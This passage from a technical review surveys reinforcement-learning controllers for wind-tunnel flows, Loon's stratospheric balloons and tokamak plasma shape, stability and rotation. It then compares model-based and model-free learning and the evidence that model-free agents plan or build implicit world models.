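The channel agents ran only in simulation. Wind-tunnel experiments avoid the sim-to-real gap and produce data much faster. The simulation by Beneitez and colleagues took about an hour to produce 3,000 rounds of action and response, but a tunnel can produce as many in seconds. A bad action in a tunnel usually does no harm, so an agent can learn there by trial and error.

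In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake* (2025), Zhang, Xia and colleagues trained an agent on a box-shaped model car 60 centimetres long. The wake behind such a car leans to one side and switches to the other at irregular intervals. The agent received readings from 64 pressure sensors on the rear of the car and moved two flaps. It learned in 300 episodes of 40 seconds, or 3 hours and 20 minutes of running time, without a simulator or equations for the flow.

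At 15 metres a second, the agent cut drag by 3.64%. Three earlier controllers, which engineers had designed for the same car using simplified models, cut it by 0.9–2.0%. The flap motors used about 16% of the power saved. The net saving over ten minutes was 372 joules, or about 0.6 watts, compared with 108–185 joules for the earlier controllers. Those controllers were linear feedback rules, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would compare with a good predictive controller.

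Zhang and colleagues also recorded the agent's flap movements and replayed them without feedback. The benefit disappeared, so it had depended on feedback and not just on a good rhythm. A standard learning algorithm, without their design's memory and other additions, settled on nearly fixed flap angles and reduced drag less. This result fits Nayebi's theorem on memory and partial observation.

A single policy, trained on data from wind speeds of 15 and 17 metres a second, worked at speeds from 6 to 36, with slightly weaker results at the top speed. Here, too, the researchers used what they knew about scaling, giving the agent the Reynolds number and pressures scaled by the wind speed, which stay similar as the speed changes.

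Other experiments try to stop the flow from separating, or detaching from a surface, because separation reduces lift and increases drag. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Separation Control in Turbulent Wind-Tunnel Flow*, Avdiiv, Weiner and Steinfurth (2026) gave an agent one sensor, which measured the direction and strength of the flow along a sloping wall. Every 6 milliseconds the agent opened or closed three air valves together. It received a reward of +1 if the flow at the sensor then went forwards and −1 if it went backwards. The agent found a good strategy after about two minutes.

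Under the agent's control, the flow at the sensor went forwards about 53% of the time. Conventional periodic blowing, with the valves open half the time, achieved about 40%, but an optimised rhythm with the valves open an eighth of the time achieved about 51%. The optimised rhythm also worked better than the agent farther upstream. So the agent's main achievement was to discover in minutes what earlier researchers had found by systematic search.

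The first agent also relied on some of the measurements made by Avdiiv and colleagues. They credited each action only with the rewards of the next 24 milliseconds, roughly the flow's known response time. A second agent, which credited actions with all later rewards in the episode, was still fluctuating after 500 episodes.

Other comparisons with periodic forcing gave similar results. In *Experimental study on Q-learning control of airfoil trailing-edge flow separation*, the agent usually learned in less than 100 seconds and cut drag by 10.2%, compared with 9.6% for the best fixed rhythm. Avdiiv and colleagues cite a larger advantage in Fang and colleagues' skin-friction experiment, where feedback cut drag by 6.7% and the best fixed pattern cut it by 2.3%. Training can be even shorter in very fast flows, and *Closed-loop supersonic flow control with a high-speed experimental deep reinforcement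 learning framework* (2025) reports that ten seconds were enough to find a rule that increased mixing by 21.2%.

Where researchers do need a simulator, it may not have to be very detailed. Font, Alcántara-Ávila and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning for active flow control in a turbulent separation bubble*, simulated a region where the flow detaches from a wall and later reattaches. A strategy learned on a coarse grid also worked on a fine one, provided that the coarse grid captured the main features of the flow. Avdiiv and colleagues cite a 9.0% reduction in the size of the region with the learned strategy, compared with 6.8% for periodic forcing. Both grids were simulations, so the result gives little evidence of how well the strategy would transfer to a real flow.

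### Learning from recorded flows

Offline RL could avoid both new trials and repeated simulations. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fluid Controls*, Akhare, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on a simulated wing section with six sensors and three jets, in wind of randomly varying strength. They recorded 2,000 runs of a moderately good policy and trained new policies from the recordings alone. To avoid overrating actions that were rare in the recordings, they trained several estimates of each action's value and used the lowest.

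With three sensor arrangements, the new policies did about as well as the policy that had produced the data. On the simpler Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the new policies did better than the original with three of four arrangements. Moving the sensors slightly after training made performance much worse, unless the policy had trained with many slightly different sensor positions and received the current positions as an input.

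The recordings were unusually good. They came from a policy that had already learned by trial and error in the simulator, and they contained the entire state of the flow, about 1.5 terabytes for each set of 2,000 runs. Akhare and colleagues could therefore calculate what a sensor would have measured at any position, whereas wind-tunnel recordings contain readings only from the sensors that were installed.

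### Balloons in uncertain winds

The clearest commercial use of such an agent was at Loon, a sister company of Google that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. The balloons had no propellers and could only rise or sink, by pumping air out or in, so steering meant finding an altitude where the wind blew in a useful direction. The usual task was to stay within 50 kilometres of a ground station.

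Forecasts of these winds were often wrong, and a balloon could measure the wind only at its own altitude. A plan based on the forecast alone could send it to a height where the wind carried it away. Marc Bellemare and colleagues described a learned controller in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (2020). They trained it in a simulator that added random disturbances to reconstructions of past weather. This produced varied, plausible winds that differed from the forecasts the controller received.

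The agent also received an estimated wind and an error range for each altitude, which a statistical method computed from the forecast and the available measurements. The error range was narrow near the balloon's recent path and wide elsewhere. An agent with this information can learn when to prefer a mediocre wind it has just measured to a better one that is only forecast.

Loon's earlier controller, StationSeeker, followed a hand-designed rule. It steered balloons into winds that blew towards the station when they were outside the 50-kilometre range, and into slow winds when they were inside it. In a 39-day test over the Pacific Ocean, balloons with the learned controller stayed in range 79% of the time, compared with 72% for StationSeeker, which reduced the time out of range by a quarter. Loon put the learned controller into regular use, but closed in 2021 because the business wasn't viable.

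Unlike the wind-tunnel agents, the balloon agent learned entirely in a simulator. The algorithm was model-free, but the table of estimated winds served as part of an explicit model because it showed where the balloon would drift at each altitude. The simulator had to reproduce the balloon's physics, which engineers understood well, and the typical size of forecast errors. It didn't have to predict the wind on any particular day, because the balloon could measure the wind as it flew and change altitude again.

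## Learned control of fusion plasmas

Like Loon's engineers, fusion researchers train controllers away from the real machine, but they understand some parts of their system much less well.

A *tokamak* uses magnetic fields to hold a fusion plasma inside a doughnut-shaped vessel. One set of coils produces a field that runs the long way round the doughnut. A current through the plasma twists this field, and further coils move and shape the plasma. Each run of the machine, called a *shot*, typically lasts a few seconds. If control fails, the plasma can hit the wall and lose its current within milliseconds. This event, called a *disruption*, puts large forces on the vessel.

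Physics models predict the plasma's position and shape well, some instabilities partly, and the temperature and rotation inside the plasma poorly. Researchers have trained controllers for all of these, using different substitutes for the real machine.

### Position and shape

A plasma weighs so little that the forces on it are almost always in balance. Its pressure pushes outwards, and the magnetic field pushes back on the currents inside it:

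∇p = j × B,

where p is the pressure, j the density of the current and B the magnetic field. For a plasma that looks the same all the way round the doughnut, this becomes the *Grad–Shafranov equation*. Given the currents in the coils and the distribution of pressure and current in the plasma, a computer can solve it for the plasma's boundary. Turbulence matters only through its effect on those distributions.

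Tall plasmas confine heat better, but the field that stretches a plasma vertically also makes its height unstable. If the plasma drifts up slightly, the field pushes it further up. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% of 251 recent shots on the EXL-50U, a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN, ended in a disruption. Vertical displacement caused 77% of those disruptions.

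The instability is nevertheless simple. In one shot that Xing and colleagues examined, the full model of the plasma, coils and vessel had 386 variables. For one of their controllers, they reduced these to two, a deviation that grows and one that dies out. This is the favourable case in the data-rate theorem, where a system has many variables but few unstable directions.

In conventional shape control, a program first reconstructs the plasma's boundary by finding the solution of the Grad–Shafranov equation that best fits the magnetic sensor readings. PID-family controllers then adjust the coils to reduce the difference between this boundary and the target shape.

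In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced both steps with one neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained it with a model-free algorithm in a simulator that solved the Grad–Shafranov equation together with equations for the coils. They varied uncertain plasma properties during training and used the reward to steer the policy away from conditions that the simulator modelled poorly. The network then ran unchanged on the real machine, where it produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

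The method still had drawbacks, including lasting errors and slow training. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation, cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less, and tested the new controllers on TCV. In *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026) used the physics more directly, building a TCV controller around a neural network that applies the Grad-Shafranov equation in reverse.

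### Control without reconstructing the plasma

In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to DIII-D, a mid-sized tokamak in San Diego. Every quarter of a millisecond, their network took the coil currents and readings from up to 94 magnetic sensors and computed commands for 18 coils. It reached its targets from the first shot without further tuning.

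The controller is "reconstruction-free" only when running, because its training simulator solved the Grad–Shafranov equation throughout. A comparison of two training methods shows how much the simulator's details mattered. In the earlier method, the simulated plasma cooled during each episode. The resulting controllers kept errors in shape and position below about 2 centimetres at low plasma pressure, but the errors grew as the pressure rose. In the later method, Subbotin and colleagues scaled measured temperatures and densities by a factor that stayed fixed within each episode. Errors no longer grew with pressure, and one controller's average deviation from the target shape was below 1.2 centimetres in most shots.

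The largest remaining error, about 4 centimetres, was in the height of the X-point, where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. That height depends on the current at the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled for. The controller's errors therefore occurred where its simulator was incomplete, even in the area that physicists model best.

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a controller in the same simulator to follow changing target shapes despite broken sensors. They selected 120 varied shapes from 329,000 past plasma states and switched the target every quarter of a second. In each episode, they blanked each magnetic sensor with a probability of 30%. The average error in simulation was 2.0 centimetres for a shape outside the training set and up to 5.2 centimetres for extreme shapes. The controller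 also made two shape changes on DIII-D.

During training, Sorokin and colleagues attached a linear readout to the network's last hidden layer and trained it to give the distance between the present boundary and the target. This worked, so a controller without a separate reconstruction step can still contain something close to a reconstruction. But the training explicitly encouraged this, so it isn't evidence that such information would appear by itself. The readout also describes only the present shape and doesn't predict the effect of a coil command, so it isn't a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues.

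All these controllers took over an existing plasma. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained one to grow a small plasma into its final shape, using a simulation of the Chinese tokamak EAST. This includes lifting the plasma off the wall into a *divertor* configuration, in which the magnetic field guides escaping particles to a separate part of the vessel. The controller reached this configuration in 86% of 1,024 test scenarios but held it to the end in only 58%. Most failures occurred at high current densities, which Adishchev and colleagues believe may not be feasible without extra heating.

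### Simpler physics on the EXL-50U

A simulator can leave out a lot and still be good enough for a limited task. In *State-Space model-enabled Reinforcement Learning for magnetic configuration control on EXL-50U*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) treated the plasma as a ring that can move but not change shape. A million training steps took 30 to 40 minutes on one graphics card. The policy received the errors in the plasma's current, radial position and height, and set the voltages of six groups of coils. A conventional controller handled the fast corrections to the height.

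The policy controlled the plasma for 650 milliseconds in one shot. Its average radial error was 0.5 centimetres, compared with 1.6 in a similar shot under PID control. The average error in the current was about 6 kiloamperes in both shots, against a target of 500, but the largest error was 32 kiloamperes under the policy and 19 under PID control. One shot with each controller is too few to establish which is better.

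The policy couldn't fully sustain divertor plasmas. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the rigid ring, which has no X-point and can't deform. The policy had also let the current in some shaping coils fall almost to zero, because its reward didn't depend on shape.

In simulation, Xing and colleagues controlled the height of the plasma with PID, a learned policy, and a linear controller calculated from their two-variable model. They trained the policy and designed the linear controller for one shot, then tested all three on a reconstruction of another. The linear controller left a lasting offset and never settled within 5 millimetres of the target. Adding an integral term, like the running total in the heating controller, cut its time-weighted error by about 90%. An integral term also cut the learned policy's error by nearly 80%, to less than half that of PID. In both cases, the integral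 term supplied a correction for the new shot that the original design had not included.

The learned policy then controlled the real plasma in more than ten shots. In seven of them, Xing and colleagues compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the policy. Typical errors were 1 to 5 millimetres for both, but the policy used less coil voltage in all seven. In one shot, the policy was left running while the plasma current ramped down, and control became visibly worse because the plasma no longer behaved like the one in the training model.

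### Predicting instabilities from past shots

In a *tearing instability*, magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, forming islands through which heat escapes. The instability can end in a disruption. Physicists understand the basic mechanism, but the instability's onset depends on fine details of the current, pressure and rotation that simulators can't predict reliably and fast enough for control.

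Jaemin Seo and colleagues published a way round this in 2024. They trained a neural network on past DIII-D shots to predict the plasma's pressure and chance of tearing a short time ahead from measurements and actuator settings. They then used this predictor to train a control policy. The reward rose with the pressure as long as the chance of tearing stayed below a chosen limit. On DIII-D, the policy adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape, and kept the pressure high while avoiding the instability.

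This controller needed an explicit model, but no equations for tearing. The model could be quite limited because the policy only had to learn which settings made tearing likely, not how an instability would develop once it began.

### Rotation without a physics simulator

The plasma also spins round the doughnut, often at more than 100 kilometres a second. The speed differs between the core and the edge, and this *rotation profile* affects how stable the plasma is and how well it holds its heat. Existing controllers can regulate the average speed, but the whole profile is harder to control because a push at one depth changes the speed at others. Physics simulators don't reproduce these changes accurately enough.

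In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026) therefore worked only from records of about 18,000 past DIII-D shots. Each record covered about four seconds in 20-millisecond steps, for a total of roughly 3.6 million steps. They described each rotation profile with four numbers, which captured more than 99% of the variation between profiles.

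They used these records to train 25 neural networks, each on a different random resampling of the data. Each network takes the recent states of the plasma and the actuator settings, and predicts an average and a spread for the state 20 milliseconds later. This is an explicit world model, close to Richens and colleagues' definition, although no one wrote down any physics for it.

The policy then trained on simulated shots using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard model-free method. For each shot, the program picked one of the 25 networks at random to simulate the plasma. The networks disagree most where the records are thin, so a policy that exploited one network's mistakes would tend to fail with the others. The policy controlled the power and torque of the heating beams, gas flow into the vessel, and microwave heating. Its inputs included the present profile, the present target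 and the target 0.2 seconds ahead. Sonker and colleagues took each target from another shot in the same experimental session, so that the machine could plausibly reach it.

They compared this policy with 12 alternatives on simulated versions of three past shots. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the achieved and target profiles for five of the 13 methods.

| Method | Tracking error |
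|---|---|
| PPO policy trained inside the 25 learned models | 29.5 |
| Best model-free method trained directly on the records | 32.1 |
| Best other model-based method | 33.0 |
| Imitation of the actions in the records | 36.5 |
| Worst method, also model-based | 91.4 |

The seven model-based methods, including the winner, did about as well as the five model-free ones, with an average error of 55 compared with 54. Imitation did better than nine of the 12 reinforcement learning methods. Sonker and colleagues attribute this to the safeguards that many of these methods use against unfamiliar actions, which they say made the policies too cautious with so little data.

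The winner's lead is also less certain because the methods were scored on the same 25 networks that the winner had trained in. The tests averaged the networks' predictions at every step instead of picking one network per shot, but averaging would not remove errors that the networks shared. The winning policy could have learned to exploit those errors, while the model-free methods trained without the networks. Access to the networks didn't guarantee a good score, since the worst method had it too, but the winner's lead of 2.6 over the best model-free method is small enough for this bias to explain.

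### The rotation controller on DIII-D

Sonker and colleagues had time to test only the winning policy on the real machine, and they report one shot. The policy took over after 1.5 seconds and adjusted the beams to bring the rotation towards its target. When the target dropped at 3 seconds, the policy sharply increased the gas flow and slightly reduced the beams' twisting force, and the rotation fell. The extra gas alone couldn't have caused the whole slowdown. Sonker and colleagues suspect that the plasma moved into a slower state and stayed there.

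At 4.5 seconds the target rose slightly. The rotation near the core then jumped, for reasons that Sonker and colleagues could not identify. It later returned towards the target without any action by the policy. The rotation followed changes in the target, but with a steady offset.

When Sonker and colleagues simulated a similar sequence of targets in the learned models, the policy tracked them noticeably better than it had on DIII-D. They attribute much of the difference to the measurements. The 25 networks had learned from smooth profiles that analysts compute after a shot, but during a shot the policy received noisier estimates from a faster program. A sim-to-real gap can therefore arise even when the simulator is trained entirely on real data. The records also spanned more than a decade of upgrades to DIII-D, so some came from earlier versions of the machine.

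A single shot without a comparison controller shows that the method can work on a tokamak, but not that it works better than imitation or a model-free method would.

### A policy with a predictive model's memory

*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control* (Sonker, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) addressed some of these weaknesses. Two plasmas can have the same profile at one moment and then develop differently, so the policy needs more than the latest readings. The networks that predict the plasma carry a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that summarises the shot so far and is updated at every step. Sonker and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the average hidden state of 25 of these networks, and gave its output to the policy as an extra input.

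They also built a second test model with a different design, a transformer, to check whether policies were exploiting errors in the first. The table shows the average penalty for rotation control. This penalty is mostly squared tracking error, so lower is better. The standard errors range from 12 to 35.

| Policy's information | Penalty in the original models | Penalty in the transformer |
|---|---|---|
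| Latest readings only | 383 | 372 |
| Last ten readings and actions | 375 | 469 |
| A memory learned from the reward | 362 | 441 |
| Latest readings and the time since the start | 316 | 418 |
| Latest readings and the hidden state | 299 | 345 |

The policy with the hidden state did best in both the original models and the transformer. In the original models, its penalty was 22% lower than that of the policy with only the latest readings. In the transformer it was only 7% lower, which could be due to chance. This suggests that scores in the models used for training overstate how well a policy performs. The transformer learned from the same records as the original models, so testing in it can't reveal errors that come from the data.

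In the experiments of Ozan and colleagues, a model helped an agent with few sensors but also gave it a memory, which left open whether the model's predictions or the memory helped. The table also bears on this question, because a memory learned from the reward alone helped less than one learned by predicting the plasma. At every step, prediction gives a network a much more detailed signal to learn from than the reward does.

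Correcting the mismatch in measurements had a far larger effect. Sonker and colleagues trained another network to turn the smooth profiles into imitations of the noisy ones available during a shot. When they tested policies on such noisy profiles, the penalty for rotation was 1,032 without this preparation and 405 with it.

Planning with a learned model while the controller ran worked almost as well as the trained policy. The best planner had a penalty of 304, compared with the policy's 299, but it took 42 milliseconds per decision, while the policy took 0.29. DIII-D's control cycle allows 20 milliseconds, and the measurements use about half of that. On this task, the policy's advantage over the planner was therefore mostly speed.

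The learned models predict accurately only a short time ahead. For the main component of rotation, they accounted for 99% of the variation one step ahead but only 65% after 0.4 seconds. They are still accurate enough for a controller that receives new measurements every 20 milliseconds.

Sonker and colleagues tested the policies in two shots on DIII-D, one to control the plasma's rotation and the other its electron temperature. The typical error was 27 kilometres a second for rotation, or 20% of the average target, and 52% of the average target for temperature. In the second shot, the temperature was already rising steeply when the policy took over. The policy cut the beam power and left the microwave heating off, but the plasma was still too hot on average. They present the shots as demonstrations, and neither included a comparison with another controller.

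Offsets persisted in both shots, even though the new policies received a running total of past errors. Unlike the total in the heating controller, this one gradually discounts old errors, so it can settle at a constant value without forcing the error to zero.

### Controllers that tolerate a wrong model

ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, has never run, so there are no records of past shots to learn from. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) asked whether a policy could work on ITER despite errors in the physics model. They trained a policy in a simulation of an ITER-scale plasma to control the stored heat and the *safety factor*, a measure of how tightly the magnetic field twists near the edge. The policy adjusted the plasma current, the beam power and the plasma's height relative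 to its width.

They trained it with one theory of how heat leaks out of the plasma, then tested it with two others without retraining. They also changed the density, the pressure near the edge and the share of beam power that the plasma absorbs. The typical error was 3.2% under the training physics and 5.3% and 4.3% under the alternatives, though the targets differed between these tests. Most failures under the training physics occurred when the current and beam power were both at their upper limits, so the actuators were the main constraint.

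The policy's form probably explains much of this tolerance. Every half second, it adds a small change to each actuator setting rather than choosing the setting directly. If the plasma responds less than expected, the policy can keep adding changes. The heating controller compensates for an open window in a similar way.

Feedback of this kind can't correct a faulty sensor. To test whether the policy responds to measurements instead of replaying memorised settings, Choi and colleagues added 50 megajoules to the reading of stored heat while the target was 270. The policy passed the test by cutting the heating until the reading was close to 270 again, which left the true value at about 223. On a real machine, the same response to a faulty sensor would hold the plasma in the wrong state.

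All three versions of the physics were simulated with the same machine geometry and the same method of computing the magnetic field. The result shows that the policy can handle the differences between current theories, but a real plasma may differ from all of them.

### What takes the place of the equations

In tokamak research, "control without a model" usually means that the controller solves no equations while it runs. The networks for shape control were trained entirely in a physics simulator. For tearing and rotation, researchers had no adequate simulator, so they trained a predictor on data from past shots. In both cases, the controller practised on a model that predicted the effects of its actions, even when that model was not built from physics equations.

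One exception is the EXL-50U's PID controller, which Xing and colleagues call model-free because engineers tuned it on the machine without a model. It typically holds the plasma's height to within millimetres when the plasma rests against a solid surface, but divertor plasmas often keep oscillating by about 5 centimetres. In the May study on rotation, the best model-free method learned directly from the records and never predicted the plasma's next state. Its error was only 9% higher than that of the winning model-based method, in a test that may have favoured the winner. This is the best evidence from tokamaks that a predictor might be unnecessary even for a complicated task, but nobody has reported running that policy on the machine. Alternating the two policies over a series of real shots would be a much better test than scoring both in the learned models.

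Even that method relies on knowledge others had to obtain. Engineers produced DIII-D's records by operating the machine for years with conventional controllers, many of them based on physics models, so the records cover only the conditions those controllers could reach. A new reactor will have no such records, so its first controllers will have to start from the equations or from other machines' data.

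## Whether model-free learners build models anyway

The model-free policy that nearly matched the winner on DIII-D's records may not have needed a predictive model, or its network may have learned an implicit one in training. Comparing scores shows how much an explicit model helps, but to find an implicit one, researchers have to inspect the network or test it on changed tasks.

### Why a model saves trials

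Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared the two approaches on a problem simple enough for exact analysis. The system is linear:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t).

Here x is a list of n state variables, u is a list of d inputs, and w is random noise. A and B are tables of numbers that the learner doesn't know. The controller should minimise the sum of the squared state variables, which means holding them near zero. The learner gets N rounds of practice, each T steps long.

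The model-based method applies random inputs, estimates A and B from the results, and calculates a controller as if the estimates were exact. The model-free method, policy gradient, adds random noise to the inputs its current rule chooses. It then shifts the rule towards inputs that were followed by lower costs, without ever estimating A or B.

In the cases Tu and Recht analysed, with n state variables, d inputs and N rounds of T steps, the model-based controller's excess cost is at most proportional to nd/N when N is large, and no method can improve on that dependence on n and d. The simplest policy gradient's excess cost is at least proportional to T²dn³/N. With ten state variables and rounds of 20 steps, policy gradient therefore needs roughly 40,000 times as many rounds to match the model-based controller, ignoring constant factors.

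The gap is so large because the model-based method learns from how every variable changed at every step. Policy gradient learns only from the costs, and each cost reflects the noise of many steps as well as the action. Engineers reduce this problem by subtracting the expected cost. If the algorithm has the exact expected cost from every state, the factor of 40,000 falls to about 200. If it also has the exact advantage of each action over the rule's usual choice, the factor falls to about two. But Tu and Recht assumed that the algorithm had these values, which depend on A and B and would normally take a model, or many more trials, to obtain.

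This comparison favours the model, because a linear model can describe a linear system perfectly. Tu and Recht report a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more trials but perform better in the end, because a model's errors don't affect them. A model seems to save the most trials when the system has a simple structure that the model can capture. If the system is just a table of states and actions, the best guarantees Tu and Recht cite for the number of trials grow equally fast with the size of the table for both approaches. But Sun and colleagues constructed systems with more structure in which the number of trials any model-free algorithm needs doubles with each additional step of the task, while a model-based algorithm needs far fewer.

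### When a policy exploits its model

A policy trained in a model learns to do whatever scores well there, including things that score well only because the model is wrong. Suppose a planner compares 100 familiar plans, each truly worth 10 points, with 100 unfamiliar ones, each worth 5. The model's estimates are typically off by 0.1 for the familiar plans and by 3 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will be about 10.3 among the familiar plans and about 12.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner chooses an unfamiliar plan and gets 5 points. Searching more plans makes the estimate more misleading. With 10,000 unfamiliar plans, the highest estimate rises to about 16.5, but the chosen plan is still worth 5.

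David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2018. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their agent as the first to learn successfully at scale inside a model built from images. In one setting of a video game where the player dodges fireballs, the policy survived for about 2,100 steps in the learned model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. It had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, the policy could no longer rely on such quirks, and it survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

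Further trials on the real system can also correct the error, because a plan that exploits it fails and the failure becomes new training data. A policy that learns only from old records gets no such correction, which is why the DIII-D researchers trained theirs in 25 networks instead of one.

### Scores after equal experience

Dreamer is the best-known family of model-based agents. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent as having three parts. A world model compresses observations into a compact internal state and predicts how that state will change and what reward will follow. An actor chooses actions, and a critic estimates the long-run reward. The actor practises on sequences that the world model generates. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), DreamerV3 performed strongly on more than 150 tasks with the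 same settings.

Atari 100k, a standard benchmark, gives each agent 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games. Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. DreamerV3's published average is about 112%. TWISTER, a 2025 relative of Dreamer that uses a transformer as its world model, averaged about 162%, and EfficientZero V2, a 2024 agent that plans with a learned model, averaged about 243%. BBF, a model-free agent that Max Schwarzer and colleagues published in 2023, averaged about 225%.

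So a model-free agent can beat most model-based ones with very little experience. But BBF is also trained to predict its own internal summary of the screen a few steps ahead, given its actions. It never plans with these predictions, so "model-free" accurately describes how it acts. The label is misleading about what BBF learns, though, because learning to make the predictions shapes the network that chooses its actions.

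Model-based agents can also stay ahead of model-free ones when experience is plentiful. Danijar Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on Minecraft, where a player must make a series of tools before mining a diamond. They compared it with three model-free agents, and only DreamerV3 found diamonds. After 100 million steps, it reached about nine of 12 milestones in an average episode, while the best model-free agent reached about seven.

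Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned entirely from recordings and found them without any practice in the game, though in fewer than one attempt in a hundred. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that the agent needed only a small amount of video with recorded actions to learn what the actions do. Its world model is still far from a full copy of Minecraft. It has a short memory and often gets the player's inventory wrong.

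### Models that predict only what matters for reward

An agent can act well with such an inaccurate model if the errors don't affect its choices. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, takes this idea further. Its model is trained to predict, a few steps ahead, only the reward, the long-run value of the position and the move that the agent's own search would favour. MuZero plans by searching through these predictions, without having to predict the next screen or board. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, although AlphaZero's designers had programmed the rules into its search.

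Researchers call a model *value-equivalent* if planning with it gives the same values as planning with the true system. With r for the immediate reward, v for the value of the next state, and p̂ and r̂ for the model's versions, the condition is

r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a)·v(s′) = r̂(s,a) + Σ p̂(s′|s,a)·v(s′)

for every state, every action and every value function v that matters for the task. (The full definition also discounts later rewards.)

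Suppose an action leads half the time to state X, worth 10 points, and half the time to state Y, worth nothing. A model that always predicts a third state, worth 5, is value-equivalent even though all its probabilities are wrong. If Y later becomes a disaster worth −100, the model will still predict the state worth 5. Adding goals rules out more of these wrong models, which fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues that an agent with a wide enough range of goals must have the probabilities approximately right.

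There is also evidence that capturing the right details matters more than capturing more of them. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) cites a benchmark, World-in-World, in which models that got the effects of actions right led to more success than models that only produced accurate images.

### Planning inside a model-free agent

Even MuZero's limited model is explicit, because its designers built a component to make the predictions. DRC, a model-free agent that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has no such component, yet it outperforms MuZero at the puzzle game Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates how DRC does this.

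Bush and colleagues trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps on a version of Sokoban in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable, whatever feedback comes later. The agent's network has three layers, each holding 32 numbers for every square and updating them three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues used *linear probes* to read these numbers. A linear probe scores each possible answer to a question by taking a weighted sum of the 32 numbers for a square. The researchers fit the weights after the agent has finished training, so the probe can't influence what the agent learns. By contrast, the readout in the DIII-D shape controller was part of the controller's training.

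For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Both performed far better than probes given only the board. With just 160 weights each, they could hardly have computed the agent's future moves themselves, so the information must already have been in the network.

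Together, the answers for all the squares formed a plan of routes linking boxes to targets, though the plan often had a flaw such as a missing step. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets over successive updates. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

A successful probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information, so Bush and colleagues also intervened on the network. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' weights to the network's internal numbers so that it would represent the short route as one the agent would never take and the long route as its plan. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights instead.

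| Route they tried to change | Layer 1, probe / random | Layer 2, probe / random | Layer 3, probe / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 95% / 34% | 90% / 30% | 99% / 28% |
| A box's | 56% / 32% | 73% / 31% | 81% / 4% |

When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the network had 15 more updates, and the decoded plan came to match the agent's later actions more closely. They also tested copies of the agent saved during the first 50 million training steps. The more accurately the probes could decode a copy's plan, the more additional levels it could solve when given the extra time.

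This is strong evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan, at least in this game, but weaker evidence that it learns a world model. Bush and colleagues used probes to decode what the agent was going to do and where it would push the boxes, not what would happen if it took other actions. The network must contain some information about how boxes move in order to reject a blocked route, but they didn't extract that information.

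The conditions were also favourable because the agent could see the whole board, the game had no randomness, and the network's layout matched the grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and a second network design, but they say it is an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

Work on networks that learn to continue sequences gives reason for more caution about implicit models. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. Probes could recover the position of the pieces, and changing the recovered position changed the moves the network predicted. Other researchers have disputed how complete this account is. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites one analysis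 that found a causal role for the board representation and another that found the network's model of the game to be fragmented.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. If two taxi routes end at the same corner, the same onward journeys are possible from both, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. If the routes end at different corners, it should accept at least one continuation after one route that it rejects after the other. The test works for any system with a finite number of states and fixed rules, and it doesn't require looking inside the network.

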